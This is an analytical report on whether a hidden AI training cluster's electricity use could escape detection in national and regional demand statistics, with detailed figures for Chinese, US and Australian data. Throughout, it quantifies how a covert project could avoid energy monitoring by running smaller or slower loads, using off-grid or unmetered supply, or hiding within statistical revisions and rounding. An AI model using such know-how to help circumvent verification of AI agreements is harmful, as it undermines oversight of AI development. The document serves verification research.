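# Can a hidden AI cluster's electricity use be lost in the error of national and regional demand statistics?

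## Why would a hidden AI cluster show up in electricity figures?

Monitoring electricity demand is one proposed way to check whether states comply with an international agreement that limits the training of artificial intelligence (AI). Training a large AI model can take tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and a group of chips that size can draw as much power as a city. A covert cluster is such a group that a state operates, at one or more sites, without declaring it. Its hidden load is the average power it draws, including cooling and other overhead. Unless the state builds separate off-grid generators, ordinary power plants must supply the cluster, and their extra output enters the totals that grid operators and statistical agencies publish. Whether an inspector could detect the load depends on its size and on how much those totals vary for other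 reasons.

The agreements are still proposals. Most would cap the computation used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary arithmetic steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a cap, from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest to 10^27 in the two most permissive. The strictest would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a widely used data-center chip, and the field uses its computing capacity as a unit, the H100-equivalent.

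Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to cap their own AI programs unless they can check that rivals observe the cap too, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Inspectors would have to confirm both that declared computing does what its owner claims and that no undeclared computing exists. Even thorough visits to declared sites cannot reveal a site that is missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public evidence links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, several times the number needed for a hidden cluster of a few hundred megawatts.

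### What verifiers have proposed

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect an unauthorized training run or data center. Energy monitoring is one of five that a state could use without the suspect's consent. The inspecting state could work passively, using grid data obtained through espionage, or actively, using devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then use the energy reaching a data center to estimate how much computing the site does and whether that exceeds the limit. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues give no figure in megawatts and acknowledge that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

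Their calculation starts from a data center that the inspector has already found. With national statistics, the inspector knows the total and has to work out whether an undeclared site accounts for part of it. The GDP precedent is closer to this task because it also relies on a mismatch between a reported number and the number expected from other evidence.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list "power grid analysis" among the tools of national intelligence agencies and note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They do not estimate how often the method would miss such a load or raise a false alarm. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and they judge that too little to expose a secret data center. Twenty such sites working on one training run would hold the same 100,000 chips. They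 advise putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory onward than into searching for buildings. They do not say at what size above 6 MW grid analysis would begin to work.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility can see a steady 10 MW customer in its records but can't tell from the size of the load that it is AI, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look much the same. Similarly, an unexplained 300 MW in a national total would only give an inspector a reason to look further.

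The most detailed numbers so far come from Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, which uses readings from local feeder lines and customers' meters to study groups of as few as 16 chips, drawing about 26 kW. A suspected state would have to grant access to these readings. Published statistics are far less detailed, but anyone can read them.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

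Electricity statistics mostly report energy, while engineers describe data centers by their power. Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Multiplying it by time gives energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh). Converting a number of chips into an annual energy figure takes several steps, and much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from stopping at different steps.

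An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which holds eight of them along with processors, memory and fans, is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research group's public catalog of AI data centers, adds 14% for network switches and management machines to get the site's "IT power". Cooling, lighting and conversion losses raise the whole site's peak demand by another 20% at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. Average consumption, however, is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

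| What the figure includes | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.70 kW | 70 MW |
| Complete server | 1.28 kW | 128 MW |
| All IT equipment | 1.45 kW | 145 MW |
| Whole site at peak | 1.7–2.0 kW | 174–204 MW |
| Whole site, average over time | 1.0–1.6 kW | 105–163 MW |

Scher and Thiergart's 130 MW, in the second row, is the servers' full rated power, with no allowance for cooling or idle time. Leaving out cooling lowers the estimate and leaving out idle time raises it, so the figure happens to fall within the range for average draw, which is the quantity that matters here. Parshall assumes that servers run at about 80% of their rating and that cooling adds 60%, which gives roughly 1.6 kW per chip, the top of the range. Parshall's figure is probably the better guide to a covert cluster, since its operators would have little reason to leave scarce chips idle.

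Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a catalog entry updated in November 2026, covers one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, and lists it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 kW in Scher and Thiergart's figure. Part of the gap arises because Horinger's number covers all IT equipment and theirs covers only the servers; with all IT equipment counted, an H100 needs 1.45 kW. The rest comes from the chips. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, note that US export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in both performance and efficiency. Both figures exclude cooling and assume full load, so neither cooling nor idle time explains any of the difference.

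Horinger would draw between 120 and 200 MW averaged over the year. This assumes that the rest of the facility adds 20 to 50% to the IT power, the range Epoch AI gives across its catalog, and that average use is 60 to 80% of capacity. The true range is wider, because Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value only 80% of the time.

The running example from here on is a hidden load of 300 MW. That is about one and a half to two and a half times Horinger's present average draw, and within the range the site would reach in early 2028 if it grows to 351 MW of IT power, as Epoch AI projects. Running all year, the example uses

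300 MW × 8,760 hours = 2,628,000 MWh, or 2.63 TWh.

One TWh spread evenly over a year is about 114 MW. Parshall puts the average American household's draw at 1.2 kW, so 300 MW would supply 250,000 homes.

The same cluster is harder to see in annual data if it runs for only part of the year. Running at 300 MW for 100 days uses 0.72 TWh, as much as a steady load of 82 MW uses in a full year.

The energy needed for a given amount of training, by contrast, hardly depends on how fast the operator works. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years, which works out to about 0.57 TWh. A 300 MW cluster of H100s would use the same energy in about 80 days. A state could therefore violate even the most permissive of the proposed caps with about a tenth of the load in the running example, if it was willing to wait. A run at the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP,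 would take a thousandth of the energy, which a 300 MW cluster would use in about two hours. National statistics could not reveal a violation that small, but they might help detect a state that wants a lot of computing quickly.

### How better chips shrink the load

Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. The table compares Horinger with three American sites. The figures for IT power and computing capacity come from Epoch AI, with those for Omaha taken from its *Google Omaha*. The table uses IT power as a rough stand-in for average draw, because cooling raises the draw by about as much as idle time lowers it.

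| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Power per H100-equivalent | Capacity on 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.10 kW | 143,000 |
| Google Omaha | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 kW | 252,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 353,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 kW | 371,000 |

With the chips in Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, a state could match 300 MW of Horinger's hardware using about 120 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. At 40%, the load for a fixed amount of computing falls from 300 MW to 214 MW after one year and 109 MW after three. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate, 1.6-fold a year, which would reduce the load to 73 MW after three years. They also cite an estimate that better training methods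 cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If both trends held and a covert project could exploit them fully, the power needed to reproduce today's 300 MW result would fall below 20 MW within two years.

That is a pessimistic case for the inspector, and an agreement could itself slow the decline. If inspectors keep newly made chips out of undeclared sites, a covert cluster has to run on chips its operator diverted earlier, and its power per unit of computing stops improving. Hardware like Horinger's would then help the inspector. Better training methods are harder to keep from a covert project because they need no new equipment. Outside any agreement, however, Epoch AI finds that power for the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, because developers have increased computation faster than chips have improved. A state evading a fixed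 cap would not have to match that growth.

### Baselines, noise and false alarms

Finding a hidden load in total electricity demand is much like finding a leak from a water meter. Suppose a family normally uses 400 liters a day, and we take that expected figure as the baseline. If the meter shows 430 liters one day, the residual (reported use minus the baseline) is 30 liters. Residuals also occur without a leak, because people take longer baths or run the washing machine twice. The noise is the typical size of the residuals when nothing is wrong, measured as a standard deviation, and in this example it is 40 liters.

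Now a toilet starts to leak 100 liters a day. The family calls a plumber whenever a day's residual exceeds 80 liters. If the daily variation follows the usual bell curve, a house with no leak will exceed that threshold on about 2% of days (the false-alarm probability), and the leaking house will exceed it on about 69% (the detection probability). Lowering the threshold to 50 liters would raise detection to 89%, but false alarms would rise to 11%. A claim that a method "would detect" a leak therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. If the leak were 40 liters, the same size as the noise, the 80-liter threshold would detect it on only 16% of days.

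For a country, the baseline is the electricity demand that an inspector would expect in a given period with no hidden load, and the cluster's 300 MW corresponds to the leak. Detection depends less on the absolute size of that load than on its ratio to the noise, so the same cluster could stand out in one country and go unnoticed in another. Detection also depends on when the load began. An inspector who estimates the baseline from years in which the cluster was already running will count its load as normal demand, just as a family that moves into a house with a leaking toilet will take the leak for part of its normal water use.

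## What do electricity statistics cover, and how soon do they appear?

An inspector needs a figure for electricity demand to work out a baseline and a residual. No instrument measures a whole country's demand, so statisticians calculate it from other measurements. They can add up the electricity that utilities bill to metered customers. They can also take what power plants generate, add imports, and subtract exports and the energy that the wires lose as heat. Or they can survey factories, utilities and power producers and scale up the answers. Many published totals combine these methods, with a quick partial count each month and a fuller one after the year ends.

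Supply and sales should agree after an allowance for losses. If a country's plants generate 100 TWh, 5 TWh goes abroad and the wires lose 6 TWh, customers should have bought 89 TWh. A cluster connected to the grid raises generation no matter how its operator pays for the power. It also raises sales if it has an ordinary meter, but if no meter records its use, sales don't change and losses appear to grow.

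An inspector can therefore check the difference between generation and sales as well as the totals, but that difference also changes for reasons unrelated to hidden use. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024* that generation from large plants rose 3.0% in 2024 while retail sales rose 2.6%. On a total of roughly 4,300 TWh, that gap of 0.4 percentage points is about 17 TWh, more than six times the 2.63 TWh that the running example uses in a year.

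Countries also differ on whether "demand" includes losses. US figures include them. Each part of the grid has a balancing authority, an organization that keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. It calculates demand as the generation in its area minus its interchange, which Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930* defines as the net metered flow to neighboring areas. An area that generates 1,000 MW and imports 200 MW has an interchange of −200 MW and a demand of 1,200 MW.

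Shanghai seems to count consumption the same way. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026) gives 2025 consumption as 208.9 TWh, the sum of the 109.1 TWh the city generated and the 99.8 TWh it brought in. Losses are not subtracted, so the total would still include a load in the city that no meter recorded.

### What the totals leave out

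The largest gap in most demand figures is power that never crosses the public grid. The US hourly series omits demand that on-site generators serve directly, including large plants at factories and commercial sites as well as rooftop solar panels (EIA 2020). If a data center ran on its own gas turbines, the series would miss the electricity it supplied to itself.

The agency's monthly and annual reports are broader, covering every grid-connected plant of at least 1 MW, whether or not a balancing authority meters it (EIA, 2025). On-site generation for a 300 MW load would be far above that threshold, and the monthly files list each plant's output. Such generation would be left out only if it had no grid connection.

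The hourly and monthly totals don't match because the two series cover different plants. New York's grid operator does not meter most of the state's solar farms, so the hourly data omit their output. California's operator meters four power plants in Mexico, so the hourly data include them but the monthly data do not. EIA now publishes a list of the generators included in the hourly series, which lets analysts trace differences to particular plants.

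Sector figures could help an inspector because a hidden load is a larger share of one sector's consumption than of the national total. China consumed 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, which China Information News (2026) divides into 6,636.6 TWh for industry and construction, 1,994.2 TWh for services, 1,588.0 TWh for households and 149.4 TWh for farming. The running example is 0.025% of the national total but 0.13% of services. The China Electricity Council's *2024年电力行业经济运行报告*, an annual review by the power industry's association, covers a narrower category, reporting that use by "internet and related services" grew 21.7% in 2024.

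That category is the natural place to look for a data center, but it helps only if the state has classified the data center there. Statisticians generally sort consumption by the customer's line of business, so a computing hall that belongs to a manufacturer or a ministry may be counted in another category. The category is also a poor baseline because its consumption grows by more than 20% a year. Xinhua's *China's power use up 2.5 pct in Q1* (2025) reported growth of 25.7% in the first quarter of 2025. Declared data centers could account for all of that growth.

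The US hourly data have no sector split at all. Sector figures come only with the monthly reports.

### How long an inspector has to wait

The reporting lag, the time between when electricity is used and when a usable figure is published, ranges from about an hour to more than a year.

Under the instructions in EIA (2022), US balancing authorities must file each hour's demand within 60 minutes of the hour's end, and EIA posts it immediately. Generation and total interchange follow a day later, and flows between individual neighbors after two days. For the largest balancing authorities, EIA also publishes demand by sub-region one to two days later. Most of the data go back to July 2015, so an inspector can build a baseline from more than eleven years of hourly data.

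To publish this quickly, EIA releases the numbers as they arrive, mistakes included, and corrects them afterwards. Catalyst Cooperative's *out eia930 hourly operations*, a cleaned version of the data, replaces missing or anomalous values with estimates. That suits most users, but an inspector should probably keep the raw version as well, because the cleaning could replace a value that is unusual but real.

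European data appear about as quickly. European Union rules require grid operators to publish the total load of each market zone within one hour, on a transparency platform run by their association, ENTSO-E. India's national grid operator publishes a daily report, usually the next day, showing the energy supplied in each state.

China publishes electricity consumption figures monthly. The National Energy Administration released the October 2025 figure on November 21, three weeks after the month ended (GMT8 Press, *In October 2025, the total electricity consumption of the whole society increased*, 2025). It announced the 2025 total on January 17, 2026 (S&P Global, *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*, 2026). Regional figures for the year followed on March 6 (GMT8 Press, *Regional electricity consumption data for the year 2025 released, promoting industrial upgrade*,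 2026). Shanghai's own report came out in late May.

Monthly generation data is also available by province. For example, CEIC's *China Energy Production*, a commercial compilation of official data, lists 27.0 TWh for Anhui in November 2025.

Statistics are slowest to appear for small and secretive countries. For many of them, the main public source is the United Nations' energy yearbook, which draws on annual questionnaires and tends to appear about two years after the year it covers. North Korea publishes no regular electricity statistics, so outsiders rely on estimates, many of them South Korean. Access to data can also shrink, as it did when Ukraine restricted operating data about its grid for security reasons after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

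| Series | Detail | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| US hourly demand | Balancing authority | 1 hour |
| US hourly demand, sub-regions | Parts of the largest authorities | 1–2 days |
| US monthly sales and generation | Sector, state and plant | About 2 months |
| European load | Market zone | 1 hour |
| Indian daily supply | State | 1 day |
| Chinese monthly consumption | Nation, by sector | About 3 weeks |
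| Chinese monthly generation, larger firms | Nation and province, by source | About 3 weeks |
| Chinese annual generation, all producers | Nation, by source | 2 months |
| United Nations yearbook | Nation | About 2 years |

A three-week lag matters more for a single training run than for a cluster that runs for years, because 300 MW of H100s could reach even the most permissive cap in about 80 days. China released no national consumption figure for any part of 2026 until March 17, when a run that began on January 1 would have been in its 76th day.

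That late start is due to the Spring Festival, when much of Chinese industry closes for a week or more. The holiday falls in January in some years and February in others, and Chinese statisticians combine the two months to keep it from distorting comparisons, according to LowCarbonPower, a website that compiles electricity data. Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.1 pct in Jan-Feb period* (2026) gives one consumption figure for the two months combined, and the statistics bureau's *Energy Production from January to February 2026* (2026) does the same for generation.

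The energy agency does not always combine January and February. In March 2025 it gave a separate figure for February, and Xinhua (2025) reported a rise of 8.6% for that month against 1.3% for the two months together. Electricity use in January must therefore have fallen by nearly 5%. Swings of that size come mostly from the calendar, so separate figures would be of limited use to an inspector.

### China's missing generation

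China uses more electricity than any other country, and its official totals disagree with one another by amounts far larger than any data center. The plainest case is the comparison between consumption and generation. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026) puts generation for the year at 9,715.9 TWh. Set against the energy agency's figure for consumption, this leaves

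10,368.2 − 9,715.9 = 652.3 TWh,

or an average of about 74,500 MW. That is 248 times the running example. It is also physically impossible as a description of the whole country, since China cannot consume 652 TWh more than it generates without enormous imports, which it does not have.

The figures differ because the bureau's monthly generation figure includes only industrial enterprises with annual revenue from their main business of at least 20 million yuan (a little under $3 million), while the consumption figure covers all users. A coal plant easily clears the threshold, but many solar and wind farms don't, and rooftop panels on homes and shops are almost entirely absent.

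The gap has widened as solar power has spread. Bloomberg's *China's Solar Surge Is Making a Missing Power Data Problem Worse* (April 2024) put it at less than 1% of generation in 2018 and 3.5% in 2023. The published totals imply a gap of about 4.4% of consumption in 2024 and 6.3% in 2025.

The gap grew from about 432 TWh to 652 TWh in a single year. The baseline would have absorbed a constant gap, but an inspector who used larger firms' generation as a stand-in for demand would have to explain this 220 TWh of growth to within about 1% to detect a 2.63 TWh load. The consumption series is therefore a much better starting point than larger firms' generation.

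The bureau publishes a fuller count of generation two months after the year ends, in its annual communiqué, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). Generation in 2025, including small producers, was 10,575.3 TWh, up 4.8%, while the larger firms' output rose 2.2%. The communiqué labels all its data as preliminary.

This total exceeds consumption by 207 TWh, or 23,600 MW on average. Losses can't explain the gap if the national consumption figure includes them, as Shanghai's does, and China's electricity trade with its neighbors is far too small to account for it. The more likely cause is that the two figures come from different organizations. The bureau compiles generation, while the communiqué credits its consumption data to the China Electricity Council. Ember, a think tank that publishes electricity data for most of the world, notes in its *China Methodology* (2026) that the Council's figures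 for thermal generation are consistently lower than the bureau's annual ones.

### Growth rates that do not match the published levels

Dividing one year's Chinese generation by the previous year's gives the wrong growth rate. Larger firms generated 9,418.1 TWh in 2024, according to the bureau's *Energy Production in December 2024* (2025), and 9,715.9 TWh in 2025. That is an increase of 3.2%, but the official rate is 2.2%.

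The bureau explains the mismatch in a note to each release. The set of firms above the revenue threshold changes every year, so it calculates growth by comparing the same set of firms in both years, and the earlier year's total on that basis may differ from the one it published at the time. A reader can recover the revised figure for 2024 by dividing:

9,715.9 ÷ 1.022 = 9,506.8 TWh.

This is 89 TWh more than the bureau first reported, or about 10,000 MW running all year. For December alone the difference is 11.5 TWh, or 15,500 MW over the month.

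Consumption has a smaller version of the same problem, which is more troubling because consumption has no revenue threshold. The energy agency put 2024 consumption at 9.85 trillion kilowatt-hours, or 9,850 TWh, in Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.8 pct in 2024* (2025). A year later it reported 10,368.2 TWh and growth of 5.0%, which implies

10,368.2 ÷ 1.050 = 9,874.5 TWh

for 2024. After allowing for rounding in both the old total and the growth rate, the implied figure is between 15 and 34 TWh higher than the one first published. The extra day in 2024, a leap year, does not account for this. Adjusting for it would push the growth rate up to about 5.5%, further from the official 5.0%. The agency has probably revised its 2024 total upward.

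The sector figures give some idea of where the revision fell.

| Series | 2024, first published | 2024, implied a year later | Difference | As average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, all users | About 9,850 TWh | 9,875 TWh | 15–34 TWh | 1,700–3,900 MW |
| Industry and construction | About 6,390 TWh | 6,400 TWh | 2–18 TWh | 200–2,000 MW |
| Services | About 1,830 TWh | 1,843 TWh | 7–19 TWh | 800–2,200 MW |
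| Households | 1,494 TWh | 1,494 TWh | None beyond rounding | – |
| Generation, larger firms | 9,418 TWh | 9,507 TWh | 84–93 TWh | 9,600–10,700 MW |

The revision changed only the figures for industry and services, the two sectors where a data center would be counted. Household use and the small amount for farming stayed the same. The change in services alone is between three and seven times the running example. An inspector who compared the new total for 2025 with the old total for 2024 would mistake this accounting change for new demand.

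Shanghai's published totals, by contrast, match its stated growth rate. *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2024年度）* (2025), the city's previous annual report, gives consumption as 198.4 TWh. Growth from that figure to 208.9 TWh is 5.3%, the same rate the city reports.

### What rounding hides

A growth rate published as 5.0% could be anything from 4.95% to 5.05%. On 9,850 TWh, that is an uncertainty of ±4.9 TWh, or ±560 MW of average load, nearly twice the running example. A new 300 MW load would raise China's annual growth by 0.027 percentage points. This would change the published rate about one time in four, depending on how close the true rate already was to the next rounding threshold.

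Rounding also limits the precision of published totals. An annual total of "9.85 trillion kilowatt-hours" has a rounding error of up to ±5 TWh, equivalent to an average of ±570 MW over the year. For a total published as 10,368.2 TWh, the error is only ±6 MW, so an inspector can largely avoid the problem by using the most precise release and ignoring the growth rates in news reports. The same rounding produces a somewhat larger error in power for monthly totals because they cover fewer hours. China's total of 857.2 TWh for October 2025 has a rounding error of up to ±67 MW.

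However, growth rates are hard to avoid entirely. When an agency revises the previous year's total without publishing the new figure, that figure can only be calculated from the rounded growth rate. The inspector then has to choose between the old total, which is exact but out of date, and a revised total that is uncertain by more than the load in question.

### Ember's repaired series

Several organizations try to combine these sources into one consistent record, and Ember documents its method in the most detail. Ember uses the bureau's monthly generation data to track month-to-month changes in output and takes the overall level from sources with fuller coverage.

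For past years, Ember works backward from the following year's total and growth rate, as in the division above. It can't do this for the latest year, so it scales each fuel's figures up by the average correction that fuel needed in the past. It then adjusts wind and solar to match quarterly data from the energy agency and annual totals from the Energy Institute, an industry body, using a standard technique that changes the level of a series while keeping its monthly shape as close as possible to the original. Where those benchmarks have not yet appeared, it projects recent correction factors forward, compares the result with a monthly index from the China Electricity Council and assigns any difference to solar.

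January and February are reported as a combined total, which Ember splits into monthly figures. For thermal generation, the split depends on an outside source, Carbon Monitor, whose independent daily estimates capture the holiday drop. For most other sources of power, Ember interpolates linearly between December and March and scales the results to match the reported total, so the split adds no new information.

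Ember's series describes China's power mix better than any single official source, but it is less suited to finding a hidden load. Some of the recent values are forecasts of a correction, and remaining discrepancies are assigned to solar. An inspector looking for a few hundred megawatts in this series would therefore partly be testing Ember's assumptions about solar panels.

### Provinces that do not add up to the nation

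Provincial data should make a hidden cluster easier to find. A cluster drawing 300 MW all year would account for 1.3% of Shanghai's electricity consumption, about fifty times its share of the national total. But provincial figures appear later and are less complete than national ones.

The bureau publishes annual thermal and hydro generation for each province a year later than the provincial totals, so Ember estimates the most recent year from monthly data. The corrections for small producers are noisy in provinces that generate little electricity, so Ember adjusts each province's correction factor toward the national average. For solar, Ember uses a physical model that combines installed capacity with hourly weather data, and distributes the missing generation in proportion to the model's output.

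In its monthly dataset, Ember rescales the provincial figures so that they sum to the national figure for every fuel. This spreads part of any error in one province over all the others, so an inspector can't treat the provincial residuals as independent of each other. In its annual dataset, Ember takes the national total from sources with more complete coverage, and the provincial figures may not quite add up to it.

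A province's generation is also a poor measure of its consumption. The China Electricity Council reports that about 2,000 TWh crossed provincial borders in 2024, a fifth of national consumption. Inner Mongolia, where the Horinger data center is located, sent out 308 TWh more than it took in. A 1% error in that net flow would be 3.1 TWh, more than the running example uses in a year.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining sectoral discrepancies between national and provincial statistics in China*, compared China's national figures for GDP and total energy consumption with the sums of the provincial figures, and found that industry contributed most of the discrepancy in both. Differences in coverage, collection methods and double-counting could not explain it. They attribute it to provincial leaders, who overstated industrial output, and with it industrial energy use, because their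 promotion depended on growth. An inspector who takes such figures at face value could mistake the exaggeration for extra consumption in the sector with the largest loads, and raise a false alarm. Deliberate misreporting is also a concern when the state under suspicion controls the figures.

The study is twelve years old and covers all energy, not just electricity. Meters and grid dispatch records make electricity harder to exaggerate than a factory's coal use, so the discrepancy for electricity may well be smaller.

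### The coal revision of 2015

Revisions to Chinese energy data can reach back more than a decade. In the best-known correction, the statistics bureau's annual abstract in 2015 raised the coal consumption figures for every year from 2000 to 2013, by up to 14% measured by energy content. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reports that the figures for coal production rose by up to 7%, and those for total energy consumption by up to 11%.

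The abstract gave no specific explanation. EIA thought the likely reasons were familiar: national totals that disagreed with provincial reports, inconsistent reporting methods, and the difficulty of keeping accurate accounts of a very large, fast-changing market.

Coal is harder to count than electricity because it comes from many mines, sits in stockpiles and varies in heat content. A 14% error in coal data therefore does not imply a similar error in electricity data. But even a much smaller electricity error would matter, since a 1% revision to China's 2025 consumption would be 104 TWh, or an average of 11,800 MW.

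The revision also differed from year to year, so it changed the apparent growth of coal use as well as its level. This damages a baseline more than a 5% increase in every year would, because it can add a jump in demand to the record, or remove one, long after the event. An inspector can partly guard against this by saving every edition of the data as it appears and comparing it with the previous one, to distinguish revisions to the statistics from changes in the load.

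## How closely can normal demand be predicted?

Even with accurate, unrevised figures, an inspector still has to work out what demand would have been without a hidden load. Weather is the most obvious complication. The International Energy Agency's review *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that India's electricity use rose 5.8% in the first four months of 2025, before an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps. Growth for the full year was 1.4%, so use in the other eight months must have fallen by nearly 1%. Weather normalization removes such swings by estimating how demand responds to temperature and adjusting the reported figures to average weather.

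### Building a baseline

Analysts usually start with degree days, which measure how much heating or cooling a day's temperature requires. Suppose buildings need neither at 18°C. A day that averages 4°C then has 14 heating degree days, and a day that averages 25°C has 7 cooling degree days. Analysts count heating and cooling separately because demand rises in both cold and hot weather, but at different rates.

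A regression then uses past data to estimate how much each factor adds to demand. A simple version for monthly data is

D = a + bH + cC + kN + gY + rt + e.

D is the month's average demand in megawatts. H and C are its heating and cooling degree days, N is its number of weekend days and public holidays, Y is an index of economic output, and t is the number of months since the data began. The coefficients b, c, k, g and r give the change in demand for one more unit of each factor, and a is a constant. The residual is e, and the other terms on the right add up to the baseline. In the regression, the coefficients are the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

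The table works through an invented January in a small country, with 31 days averaging 4°C.

| Term | Factor | Coefficient | Value in January | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Constant | – | – | 4,000 MW |
| bH | Heating degree days | 5 MW | 434 | 2,170 MW |
| cC | Cooling degree days | 12 MW | 0 | 0 MW |
| kN | Weekend days and holidays | −60 MW | 10 | −600 MW |
| gY | Output index | 60 MW | 104 | 6,240 MW |
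| rt | Months since the data began | 8 MW | 60 | 480 MW |
| | **Baseline** | | | **12,290 MW** |

If the baseline is 12,290 MW and reported demand is 12,500 MW, the residual is 210 MW. There could be a 300 MW cluster, with all other demand 90 MW below the baseline that month, or there could be no cluster, with other demand 210 MW above it.

The same coefficients give the weather-normalized figure. If an average January has 496 heating degree days, this one had 62 fewer, and normal weather would have added 62 × 5 = 310 MW. Weather-normalized demand is therefore 12,810 MW.

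Grid operators use larger versions of this equation. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, bases its long-term forecast on a multivariable regression with data from more than 30 weather stations, according to Mooney (2026). PJM (2026) lists inputs that include humidity, wind speed, the day of the week, employment, the number of households, rooftop solar output and appliance efficiency. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM fits 24 models for each zone of its grid, one for each hour of the day.

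### Published forecast errors

Grid operators track the errors in their short-term demand forecasts closely because they use the forecasts to schedule power plants. PJM's error for hourly peak loads was 1.17% in November 2025, or roughly 1,000 MW when demand is around 90,000 MW, according to *load forecast error*, a collection of reports from the trade publication RTO Insider. Errors grow in extreme weather. PJM overestimated demand during a winter storm in late January 2026, and Enverus, a company that sells rival forecasts, puts PJM's average day-ahead error for January 26–30 at 3.89%.

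Research models do about as well as PJM in a normal month. In Wizwand's *Electrical Load Forecasting on ERCOT 2024-2025 (test)*, a ranking of models on Texas data, the best model has an average error of 1.18%, or 713 MW, and plain linear regression comes last with 11.1%.

An inspector can't rely on errors this small, because short-term forecasts generally start from demand over the past few days. Once a cluster has run for a week, that recent demand includes its load, and so does the forecast. Day-ahead errors might reveal a large cluster switching on, but not one that keeps running.

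Error figures for monthly forecasts are harder to find because operators mostly plan either for the next day or for years ahead. Academic studies of national monthly demand commonly report average errors of about 1 to 3%.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes an unusually full record of the accuracy of its annual demand forecasts. Its National Electricity Market covers five regions in eastern and southern Australia. The table shows how far actual consumption exceeded the forecast made a year ahead, according to AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024). Negative numbers mean consumption fell short of the forecast.

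| Year | New South Wales | Queensland | South Australia | Tasmania | Victoria | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 0.6% | 0.0% | −2.6% | −2.2% | −1.3% | −0.4% |
| 2020–21 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2021–22, original | 3.9% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| 2021–22, updated | 0.7% | 0.3% | −6.5% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 2022–23 | 1.7% | −3.4% | −2.7% | −6.3% | −2.3% | −1.4% |
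| 2023–24 | 1.3% | 6.1% | −2.0% | −3.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Typical size | 1.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The last row is the root mean square of the five years' errors and uses the updated forecast for 2021–22. With the original forecast, the whole-market figure would be 2.6%.

### What remains once the weather is known

A forecast made in advance can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the weather, the economy or the number of new solar panels. An inspector reviewing a past year can put the actual values into the forecasting equation. The residual can still be larger than the original forecast error, even though using actual values removes those misjudgments.

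In 2023–24, for example, total generation for Australia's market was 185.5 TWh, 3.4 TWh more than AEMO had forecast. The table divides that difference among its sources, calculated from AEMO's figures for each one.

| Source | Effect on demand compared with forecast | As average power |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial sites used less | −2.1 TWh | −238 MW |
| Rooftop solar panels supplied more | −1.1 TWh | −129 MW |
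| Mild weather reduced heating | −0.7 TWh | −79 MW |
| Hot weather increased cooling | +0.3 TWh | +34 MW |
| Network losses were higher | +0.8 TWh | +87 MW |
| Smaller items, combined | +0.2 TWh | +17 MW |
| Unexplained | +6.1 TWh | +699 MW |
| **Total** | **+3.4 TWh** | **+392 MW** |

The known factors should have reduced demand by 2.7 TWh overall, but demand exceeded the forecast, so the unexplained excess is almost twice the original error. A large hidden load would also look like an unexplained excess of 700 MW. AEMO suggests more ordinary causes, such as households switching from gas to electricity, changes in energy efficiency, and humidity, which makes people use more air conditioning at a given temperature.

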